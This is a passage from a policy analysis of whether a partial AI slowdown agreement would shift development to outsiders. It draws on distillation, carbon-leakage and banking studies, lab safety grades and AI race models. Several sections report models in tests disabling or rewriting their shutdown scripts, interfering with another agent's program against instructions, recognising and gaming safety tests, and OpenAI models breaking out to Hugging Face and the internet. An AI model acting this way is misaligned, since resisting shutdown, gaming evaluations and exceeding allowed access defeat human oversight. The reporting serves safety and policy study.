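The best recent evidence concerns distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an insider who said one reason was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Another insider said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot. The copying was extensive. Constantin reports that Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot.

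These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and they are not enough to determine how much of the delay the safeguards caused. It is also unclear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation in general. Anthropic's paper describes distillation and access to restricted chips as the two workarounds that have kept Chinese labs close. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the models being copied and wants the government to act. Chan agrees that distillation is a serious problem but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Chinese labs have also made real advances of their own, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computing power needed to process long texts.

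The other two sources of learning, American papers and open models, may now matter less. American companies publish less of their best research than they used to, Chan says, and Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. A slowdown would therefore deprive Chinese developers of less than it once would have.

Better safeguards against distillation cut followers off from existing models. A slowdown delays only the next models, so followers could keep copying the current ones for some time before they noticed much difference.

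Suppose an outsider is eight months behind the leader and advancing at the same speed. Its own research provides 60% of that speed, and copying the leader provides the other 40%, but the help from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader halves its speed, the outsider makes about 10.5 months of progress in the first year instead of 12. It still catches up after about 32 months, though by then it is eight months behind where it would have been with no slowdown.

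The numbers are invented, but they show why negative leakage is only partly reassuring. It delays dangerous capabilities everywhere, but the parties could still lose their lead.

Several things could weaken the effect:

- **Other models to copy.** After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, Moonshot reportedly switched to models from Google and Meta. An agreement that left out even one leading American company might therefore slow Chinese developers very little.
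- **More original research.** Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation lets Chinese labs avoid investing in their own sources of training data. If copying became less useful, they might make that investment.
- **Better use of existing models.** When GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an older model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

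An agreement between the United States and China could have a much stronger effect on third countries. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, and Chan describes developers from Japan to Africa using Chinese models in the same way. If Chinese developers slowed too, these countries would have fewer new models to build on. They could still use everything already released, and some might start more ambitious programmes of their own, but few could quickly replace both American and Chinese research.

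The speeds and strengths in the table are rough judgements. "Up" means the channel increases outsiders' AI development, and "down" means the channel reduces it.

| Channel | Direction | Speed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs move abroad | Up | Weeks to months if there is capacity to rent | Strong that it is possible, but from companies avoiding chip controls |
| Companies relocate | Up | Probably a year or more | Weak; mostly warnings from companies |
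| Researchers emigrate or work remotely | Up | Months | Weak; figures on who could leave, not who would |
| Investment shifts | Up | Days for share prices, a year or more for new data centres | Weak; one company's shares rose sharply and a rival's barely moved |
| Chips become cheaper | Up, if outsiders can buy them | Weeks | Moderate for the effect on prices, weak for its size |
| Electricity becomes cheaper | Slightly up at most | Probably years | Reasoning only |
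| Customers switch | Up | Days to switch, longer to fund new models | Moderate for switching, weak for funding |
| Outsiders have less to distil | Down | Months, after a delay | Moderate that distillation matters, weak for the effect of a slowdown |
| Leaders publish fewer methods and open models | Down | A year or more | Weak for China, moderate for countries that build on Chinese models |

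## How much leakage other regulations have caused

Nobody has been able to measure how much leakage an AI agreement would cause, but economists have estimated leakage from climate policy since the 1990s, and one study measured it in British banking. Most estimates are well below the level at which leakage cancels out a policy's benefit, but a few reach or exceed it under conditions that partly resemble those in the AI industry.

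### What simulations of climate policy predict

A carbon price makes steel and cement more expensive to produce in the countries that adopt it, so production may move elsewhere. Those countries also burn less coal and oil, which lowers the world price of fuel and encourages other countries to burn more. In most simulations that include both effects, cheaper fuel causes more leakage than production moving elsewhere.

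Economists usually build a model of the world economy in which supply matches demand in every market, add a carbon price in some countries, and solve the model again. They report the result as a carbon leakage rate, which is based on emissions rather than production, so a rate of 100% means the policy leaves global emissions unchanged.

In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2013) collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. Without a charge on imports, the leakage rate was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14% and a maximum of 41%. It was higher when modellers assumed that buyers would readily swap domestic goods for foreign ones, and lower when more countries took part.

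The agreement among these 310 estimates is weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Fourteen of the 25 studies appeared in one special issue of a journal. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers can compare their results with earlier ones and adjust their settings.

A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found a higher average and a much wider range for schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 simulation studies, leakage ranged from -8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. The sample includes models of single industries and of schemes in parts of the United States, where power stations just across a state line can replace the regulated ones. In one simulation of California's scheme, leakage was 45%.

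The estimated leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each extra ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts.

Governments can also charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, as the EU's new carbon border adjustment mechanism does. Branger and Quirion found that such a charge lowers leakage by six percentage points, and Chen and colleagues found a reduction of about eight. *Models for the analysis of international interrelations of the EU ETS*, a report from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), uses two models based on rival economic theories, and an effective EU charge reduces the risk of leakage in both. But a charge on imports does little to reduce the leakage caused by cheaper fuel abroad.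 It also mainly shifts the cost of cutting emissions to countries outside the scheme, according to *The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012), an overview of an Energy Modeling Forum model comparison.

### How one simulation reached 130%

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but not for China or India. Babiker simulated cuts of this kind in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (2005) and found leakage rates as high as 130%. At that rate the treaty would raise world emissions, just as critics think a partial AI agreement would raise total risk.

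Many simulations assume that numerous firms compete and that a firm's cost per unit is the same at any size. Babiker instead assumed that a few large firms dominated energy-intensive industries, and that their cost per unit fell as they produced more. A small cost increase can then lead to further increases. A steelmaker that loses customers to a foreign rival spreads its fixed costs over fewer tonnes, so it has to charge the remaining customers more. Meanwhile, the rival's cost per tonne falls, and more customers leave.

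Carbon leakage can exceed 100% only if production moves to foreign plants that emit more per tonne, or if total production grows. For example, if 90% of the lost production moves to plants that emit 1.5 times as much per tonne, the leakage rate is 135%.

The 130% figure was the top of Babiker's range and depended on the market structure. Branger and Quirion describe leakage above 100% as theoretically possible but well outside the range of estimates they collected. Babiker's result is good evidence that increasing returns could make a partial agreement backfire, but not that they usually do.

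### What happened after Kyoto

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) used data from 40 countries and 12 industries between 1995 and 2007 to calculate the carbon emitted in making the goods those countries traded with each other. Countries with binding Kyoto targets imported about 8% more of this carbon from countries without targets than they otherwise would have. The evidence was robust in at least five of the 12 industries, including basic metals and paper, but textiles seemed unaffected.

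This is direct evidence that Kyoto caused leakage. The method controls for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a general boom in Chinese exports. But the 8% compares the extra imports with other imports, so it is not a leakage rate, which would compare them with the cut in emissions at home.

The same two economists came closer to estimating a leakage rate in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011). A country's carbon footprint counts the emissions from everything its residents consume or invest in, wherever it was made. If a country closes a steelworks and imports the same steel, its domestic emissions fall but its footprint does not. Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7% but left footprints unchanged, which would mean that leakage cancelled the whole saving.

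Leakage may not have been quite so high. Countries that ratified Kyoto may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their emissions anyway, so Aichele and Felbermayr predicted ratification partly from whether a country had joined the International Criminal Court, which should have no effect on emissions. That works only if nothing else happened to the same group of countries at the same time. Most ratified in 2002, China's first year in the World Trade Organization, and if they increased their imports from China more than other countries did for unrelated reasons, some of that increase would look like leakage. An estimate of no change is also compatible with a small fall.

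Other comparisons mix leakage with the coverage gap. Climate researcher Glen Peters found that growth in emissions from making traded goods had more than offset the Kyoto cuts, according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*. Chinese factories would have expanded a great deal even without Kyoto, so the treaty caused only part of that growth.

### What happened in carbon markets

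Chen and colleagues also reviewed studies of what companies did after emissions trading began, leaving out those with a serious risk of bias.

| Possible leak | What the studies observed |
|---|---|
| Trade in goods | No significant effect across three studies |
| Electricity trade between US states | A small but significant rise in coal power outside the schemes; a larger but very uncertain rise from other sources, notably gas |
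| Transfers between parts of one company | No significant effect overall; some in China, none among multinationals in the EU, and lower emissions even at unregulated sites in Japan |
| New investment | A significant shift to places outside the schemes, across four studies |

The investment result is the most worrying one for AI. China's pilot schemes charged an average of only about $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, yet companies were directing investment elsewhere within about three years. Studies of German and Italian companies under the EU scheme also found that investment shifted, especially in industries that trade a lot or can move easily.

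Observed leakage through trade is much lower than most simulations predict, partly because real policies were milder than the simulated ones. During most of the years studied, the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. *The economics of carbon leakage mitigation policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) uses a trade model to show that free permits let carbon-intensive producers compete on equal terms without weakening their incentive to cut emissions. Leakage may therefore have been low because companies had little reason to move, rather than because they were unable to.

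Studies of individual companies also miss leakage through cheaper fuel, because everyone pays the same world price and there is no unaffected group to compare with. Many simulations instead miss leakage through investment, the kind that shows up most clearly in the data, because they assume that capital cannot cross borders.

An AI agreement could show the same pattern. Leakage might look close to zero in the first year because customers and existing data centres had stayed where they were, even if investors were already paying for new data centres in countries outside it.

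### British banks

British regulators ran something close to an experiment between 1998 and 2007 by setting a separate minimum capital ratio, from 8% to 23%, for each bank they supervised and occasionally changing it. A bank with a higher minimum must fund more of its lending with shareholders' money, which is expensive, so it tends to lend less. Foreign banks' British branches were supervised by their home regulators, who typically required 8%, and could take over the lost business.

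Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches. They matched each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries, then checked what the branch did when those banks' requirements changed. The regulators had based their decisions mostly on banks' organisation and reporting systems, not on how fast lending was growing, so the rules probably caused the changes in lending.

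When tighter capital rules cut UK-regulated banks' lending growth by 1%, lending growth rose by about 3% at UK branches of foreign banks, which the rules didn't cover. The average branch lent only about a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, so together they offset about a third of the cut. Aiyar and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since companies could also have borrowed from banks abroad or sold bonds.

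They expected the branches to be the main leak because judging most borrowers takes local knowledge, which a branch in London has and a bank in another country usually lacks. A follow-up study by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that banking groups moved some loans from their regulated subsidiaries to their own branches, but that competition between separate banks also caused significant leakage. Rules aimed only at stopping companies from moving their own work abroad would not have prevented the leakage from competition.

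The British lending figure measures activity, as the AI leakage rate does, while the carbon figures do not. If AI development leaked at that rate, an agreement would raise total risk only if outsiders' development were more than about three times as risky per unit as the parties'.

### How frontier AI compares

Leakage tends to be larger when an activity can move easily, when outsiders offer close substitutes, when the activity has increasing returns, and when customers can switch easily. Frontier AI has all of these features to some extent, but not all of them indicate high leakage.

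AI development can move abroad as long as countries outside the agreement have chips. Data centres are expensive and fixed in place, like steelworks, but a developer can rent one abroad, as Chinese companies already do in Southeast Asia. The investment evidence is also more worrying for AI than for steel, because a steelworks can run for decades, while the AI industry has yet to build much of the computing power that will train models in three years, and companies can still choose where to put it.

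Some AI work is easier for developers outside the agreement to replace than other work. Chinese models can already replace American ones for many everyday tasks, so outsiders could win customers. Frontier work is harder to replace. A loan from a foreign branch is about as useful as one from a British bank, but a developer eight months behind cannot take over the leader's next training run. It can only do more of its own, less advanced work. This suggests that leakage at the frontier would be low at first and rise as outsiders catch up.

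AI has strong increasing returns to scale. Training a model is a huge one-off cost, each additional customer costs comparatively little to serve, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. The frontier also has only a few large firms, so the industry looks more like the one Babiker modelled than the ones in other simulations, which have many small competitors.

Increasing returns favour whoever is already large, so they could still raise or lower leakage, depending largely on who signs. If an agreement left out a developer nearly as big as the parties, that developer could win their customers, spread its costs over more users and take over much of the work. If only small developers stayed outside, they would have to spend billions of dollars before they could compete.

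Customers can easily switch AI models, which suggests that leakage would be high, though companies with sensitive data and governments that distrust foreign models would switch more slowly.

Broad coverage should reduce leakage for AI as it does for carbon, and frontier AI is concentrated in far fewer places than carbon emissions. The climate simulations without China are the closer comparison for an agreement among only American companies.

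Even if another regulation matched an AI agreement on all these features, that would not justify using its leakage rate as an estimate for the agreement. A company can stay under a carbon price or a capital requirement by paying more, but a developer determined to train above a cap has to leave or cheat. An AI agreement could also cut activity much more deeply, and halving frontier development might provoke a very different response from raising bank capital requirements by a few percentage points.

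AI developers also copy each other in a way that has no close parallel in steel or lending, which could make leakage lower than in the carbon studies, and possibly negative.

Military competition, by contrast, is a reason to expect more leakage from an AI agreement than from carbon or banking rules. Governments don't expect cement production to give them a decisive advantage over their rivals, but a government outside the agreement might expand its AI programme because a slowdown gave it a chance to take the lead, even if it gained no customers and chips became no cheaper. Carbon and banking studies measure responses to prices, costs and profits, so their leakage rates don't account for this motive.

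## Whether developers outside would be less careful

If outsiders work as carefully as the parties, a leaky agreement still lowers total risk unless outsiders do all the development that the parties give up. Arguments that an agreement does harm therefore usually depend on outsiders being riskier. The evidence for this is mixed when the outsider is China, though many critics assume it, and "riskier" can mean two things.

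### Two meanings of "riskier"

A developer may be more likely to lose control of its AI. Or it may keep full control, but it or its government may be more likely to abuse that power by using the AI for repression or conquest. A developer can pose more of one danger and less of the other. Better control would make a police state's repression more effective, because its AI would reliably do as it is told. A company with no wish to dominate anyone could still lose control of a model during training.

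People arguing about leakage often confuse concerns about who will control powerful AI with concerns about how it will behave. "If we slow down, China will get there first" usually expresses a fear about power, but the evidence offered for it is often that Chinese models do badly in safety tests. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) covers both concerns. It finds that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and an annex deals with the developer Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The finding is about how the models behave and the annex is about who might use them, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

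An agreement may also reduce one danger while increasing the other. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 5% chance that an authoritarian government uses AI to dominate other countries. An agreement gives developers more time to work on safety but shrinks the parties' lead, so the chances become 6% and 8%. People who accept these estimates could still disagree about whether to sign. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as loss of control would see a net benefit equivalent to a 2.5-point drop in the chance of losing control, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad would see a net harm equivalent to a 2-point rise.

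The word "safety" adds to the confusion. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that the regulator behind a set of Chinese AI standards is directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. It argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A developer could work hard on safety in that sense, for example by censoring political answers, and do nothing about loss of control.

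### How reviewers grade the companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3. "Existential safety" covers strategy and research for keeping future AI under control.

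| Company | Country | Overall score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

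The three leading American companies scored clearly higher than the Chinese ones. But xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba, so a voluntary American agreement that xAI refused to join would leave a low-scoring American company outside it. The differences are also smaller for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for existential safety and scored higher mainly because of their research.

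These scores can't supply the ratio for the break-even formula. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Dividing the first average by the second suggests that the Chinese companies are 2.4 times as risky, but comparing how far each average falls short of 4.3 suggests 1.4 times. We have no good reason to prefer either method, because nobody knows how grades relate to the chance of a catastrophe.

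The grades also partly measure openness, because the institute relies mainly on public information. It admits that poor transparency is difficult to tell from poor practice. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

Chinese companies publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and it is hard to say how unusual their publication rate is without a similar count for American companies.

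### What tests of Chinese models found

Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to disclose. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The test measured how easily someone else can hijack an agent, not how likely DeepSeek is to lose control of a future model. DeepSeek has since replaced the model that was tested.

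A Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested something closer to loss of control in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, when warned that shutdown was imminent, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere. V4.1 Flash did better than earlier DeepSeek models in several tests, but those comparisons don't show how it would do against American models.

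Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes similar findings by Neo Research for two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If American models still recognise tests more often, test results could exaggerate how much safer they are than Chinese ones.

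### Chinese frameworks, standards and law

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets out a process for monitoring and managing severe risks, and the laboratory applied it to existing models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The framework does not bind other developers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, a set of international safety pledges, had fulfilled them. Compliance by companies elsewhere was also patchy.

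Chinese practice is changing quickly, though. DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Index partly because it had no published safety framework. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of one, which refers to the "red lines" in a newer version of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Publishing a policy does not prove that a developer works carefully, but any estimate of the risk ratio based on the July grades would already be partly out of date.

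The Chinese government has also paid more attention to loss of control. In September 2026 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. One of its five principles includes preventing loss of control, and the preface calls for vigilance about whether self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or manage. But the framework makes promoting AI innovation the top priority. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which may make them less worried about loss of control than many American researchers are.

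Little of this is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of the TC260 framework as a toolbox, not hard law. The AI article China added to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 promises better risk monitoring but creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

American federal policy is not much stricter. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a June 2026 executive order rejected mandatory licensing and asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release. California does require companies to report critical safety incidents.

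### Releasing model weights

The clearest difference in practice is that leading Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models. People can then use these models for anything, including cyberattacks (Webster, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), and the developer cannot withdraw a model or monitor its use. Some of these models are close to the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026).

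ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests when the provider's filters were active, and in 40% without them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters, so the same training run could be much riskier if the developer publishes the weights than if it only offers access through its own servers.

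Open weights also have safety benefits. DeepSeek argues that they let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and defenders can adapt open models for their own security work. Chinese companies also may not keep releasing their most capable models openly. Under its new policy, DeepSeek will approve open release separately from online access, and it will compare each model with the best open and closed models. If the parties had slowed down, a new DeepSeek model would stand out more in that comparison and might get more scrutiny. Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

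### The parties' own record

The ratio also depends on how risky the parties are, and American companies had serious failures to contain their AI systems in 2026. In July, two models from OpenAI, which has one of the best scores in the Index, broke into Hugging Face. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, so the company paused its most advanced training for a time.

American companies run more capable models than Chinese ones and disclose more about them, so more of their failures become public. The incidents therefore do not show that American companies are less careful. Chinese companies have had incidents too. The Index mentions one at Alibaba in which AI agents acted without permission, though reviewers thought the company handled it properly.

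If the incidents mean that the parties are riskier than people thought, an agreement that slows them is worth more and can still reduce risk at higher leakage. Suppose outsiders carry three points of risk per unit. Break-even leakage rises from 33% to 50% if the parties' risk rises from 1 point per unit to 1.5. If the incidents instead mean that all frontier AI is harder to control than people thought, risk rises for both groups and the ratio may stay the same, which would leave break-even leakage unchanged.

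American companies have also become less willing to stop alone. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Competition therefore affects how careful the parties are, and an agreement that reduced it could make them more careful.

The parties could abuse power as well. The same four companies have dropped earlier bans on military use of their models. US officials accuse Chinese developers of supporting China's military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. People in different countries will disagree about which is the greater danger.

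### When limits leave the least worried in charge

Even if outsiders are no more reckless at the start, an agreement could change who develops AI. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) worries about rules with so many loopholes that following them is effectively voluntary. He fears that people concerned about AI risk would then stop developing AI while less concerned people raced ahead, and that capabilities would grow even faster relative to protective measures. Karnofsky disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president.

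Suppose careful developers do 60 units of work at one point of risk per unit, and careless developers do 40 units at three points per unit. Total risk is 180 points, or an average of 1.8 per unit. Under a voluntary limit, the careful developers cut their work to 20 units. If the careless ones don't change, the average rises to 2.3 points per unit, but the total falls to 140. The total goes above 180 only if the careless developers add more than about 13 units, or if they become more dangerous because the careful ones no longer produce safety research or set an example.

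There is some sign that American companies that worry more are also more willing to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the same order in the Index as they do by share of staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier", and xAI, which scored low in the Index, was absent from the statement. A voluntary limit might therefore leave out the company that most needed it.

An enforced law would largely prevent this within a country, because it would limit careless companies as much as careful ones. Karnofsky thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress would probably be good, even if enforcement were weak at first and there were no progress on international enforcement. This was partly because it would send a strong signal to other countries. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement were spotty and the next president were likely to overturn it. He had little confidence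 in either judgement.

The selection effect is weaker for states. A government might refuse to join because it is behind and wants to catch up, because it distrusts its rivals, or because it can't check whether they comply. None of these reasons means its developers are careless. The selection effect does apply if governments sign because they fear loss of control, since those that stay out will then tend to be the least worried. Even then, a signatory that enforces the agreement also restrains its own careless companies.

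The effect on individual researchers doesn't depend on the kind of agreement. If researchers who disagree with a slowdown move to developers outside the agreement, as Belrose predicted, those developers may become less careful even if their governments' policies stay the same.

### Outsiders other than China

GCSP reports that G42, the UAE's main AI company, has a framework for scrutinizing models more closely as they cross capability thresholds. The framework's existence doesn't show how well the company follows it. An authoritarian Gulf state might use AI for repression at home, but it would have less capacity for conquest than China or the United States.

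A group of democratic middle powers could be more careful than existing developers if it competed on reliability, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The paper argues that these countries could build frontier models together by pooling their computing power, researchers and data. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, so no middle power could easily do this alone.

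Many people would worry less about such a group abusing its power. But good intentions alone would not prevent loss of control, and a new project rushing to catch up could make mistakes that experienced companies have learned to avoid. Mistral is based in the EU, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules, and still came last in the Index. Its score reflects what it has published rather than any known accident, but the score is a reason not to assume that democratic outsiders would be careful.

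### Can anyone estimate the ratio?

No published evidence supports a numerical estimate. The studies measure disclosure, written policies and behaviour in tests, and nobody knows how to convert any of these into a probability of catastrophe.

There is at least a limit to how much more dangerous a whole project can be outside the agreement, because no chance can exceed 100%. If a party's project has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same project elsewhere can be at most four times as likely to cause one. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if people build sufficiently advanced AI soon. If the parties' projects were that dangerous, outside projects could be at most ten times as dangerous at the low end and about 1.1 times at the high end. People who think the parties' own work is extremely dangerous therefore can't consistently think that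 outsiders are many times worse.

For loss of control, it seems reasonable to try ratios from one to five when comparing major Chinese developers with the three leading American ones. The ratio would be close to one if the danger comes mostly from training methods that everyone uses and nobody knows how to make safe. It might be five if the American companies' testing, monitoring and security work well and Chinese developers lack most of them. As the ratio rises from one to five, break-even leakage falls from 100% to 20%. This range is a judgement, and a ratio below one is possible if the party to the agreement is a company like xAI.

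Even a rough range would be misleading for abuse of power, because the answer depends mostly on which governments a person trusts and on whether AI gives its owner a decisive advantage or just a useful one.

The parties can also lower the ratio by sharing safety methods. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations in the early 1960s. They think verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation on AI. Other safety techniques are harder to share because they also make models more capable. Giving them to an outsider could make each unit of its work safer but also help it catch up.

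## What models of AI races say about slowing down alone

Outsiders choose how fast to go and how careful to be, and their choices may depend on what the parties do. If the leader slows down, an outsider could speed up to overtake it, carry on as before, or relax because it has less to fear. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, offers several models of this. The models' inputs are mostly invented, so they can't predict what any real government or company would do, but they can show what someone has to assume to conclude that slowing down alone backfires.

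Most of the models have two players who have made no promises to each other. A group of parties that acts together can be treated as one player, and an outsider as the other.

### When one country cuts pollution alone

A well-known pessimistic answer comes from environmental economics. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied what happens when one country cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interests require. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model, in which every country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own. Each extra tonne cut brings less benefit as the total cut grows, and costs more as a country cuts deeper.

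When country 1 cuts an extra tonne, country 2 has less pollution left to worry about, so it cuts less than it would have. For each extra tonne in country 1, it changes its own cut by

B″ / (C″ − B″)

B″ is how much the benefit of cutting one more tonne changes as the total cut grows, and it is negative. C″ is how much country 2's cost of cutting one more tonne changes as it cuts deeper, and it is positive. The result always lies between −1 and 0. If B″ is −2 and C″ is 2, the result is −½, so if country 1 cuts ten more tonnes, country 2 cuts five fewer.

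That is a leakage rate of 50%. In this model the rate can approach 100% but never reach it, so total emissions still fall even though other countries pollute more. Brandt notes that Hoel also found cases in which total emissions rise, which can happen when countries go on to negotiate a treaty but not when they simply adjust to each other as above.

*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (2004) describes a laboratory test of the model. When the players chose at the same time, their cuts and profits changed in the directions Hoel's theory predicts, although not every change was statistically significant.

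Brandt also considers how going first could help. Suppose a country privately learns that cutting pollution is cheap, and costs are similar everywhere. By making a large cut, it reveals this to other countries, which may then cut more. An AI developer that stopped after finding something alarming in its own model might have a similar effect, because stopping is expensive, which makes it more convincing than a warning. But Brandt points out that the country that goes first is likely to be the one that expects the most from the others, so it will probably be disappointed.

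Unlike polluters, the players in an AI race care who comes first. A leader that slows down becomes less threatening, which gives its rival a reason to ease off, but also easier to beat, which gives the rival a reason to speed up. Models of AI races differ mainly in which reason is stronger.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a formal basis for the claim that narrowing a lead is dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

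A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. It can't go higher without tempting the second team to cut corners. Call the leader's safety s and its lead Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s × (1 − e). The two options are equally good when s = Δ / e, and if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would undercut it.

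In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team could gain by skipping every precaution. Suppose full precautions take 12 months and the leader is six months ahead, which is a lead of 0.5. At maximum enmity, the leader does six months of safety work and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a three-month lead, the chance is 75%. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with six months can take full precautions, while one with three months still runs a 50% risk.

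The leader in this model slows down by doing safety work, so this result is not an argument against slowing down in general. At maximum enmity, the leader spends its whole lead on precautions, and holding some of it in reserve would only make its AI more dangerous. Losing the lead is harmful when it makes nothing safer, for instance when someone steals the leader's methods or the leader pauses without doing safety research.

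Slowing too much also does harm. If a leader with a six-month lead insisted on nine months of safety work, the second team could win by doing just under three months, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%. So the model supports something like the "surgical" pause described earlier, which is slightly shorter than the lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows everything. A team that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions, while a team that can't see its rival's position chooses an average level of precaution. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and with five the figures are 80% and 83% respectively.

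### Laggards that gamble

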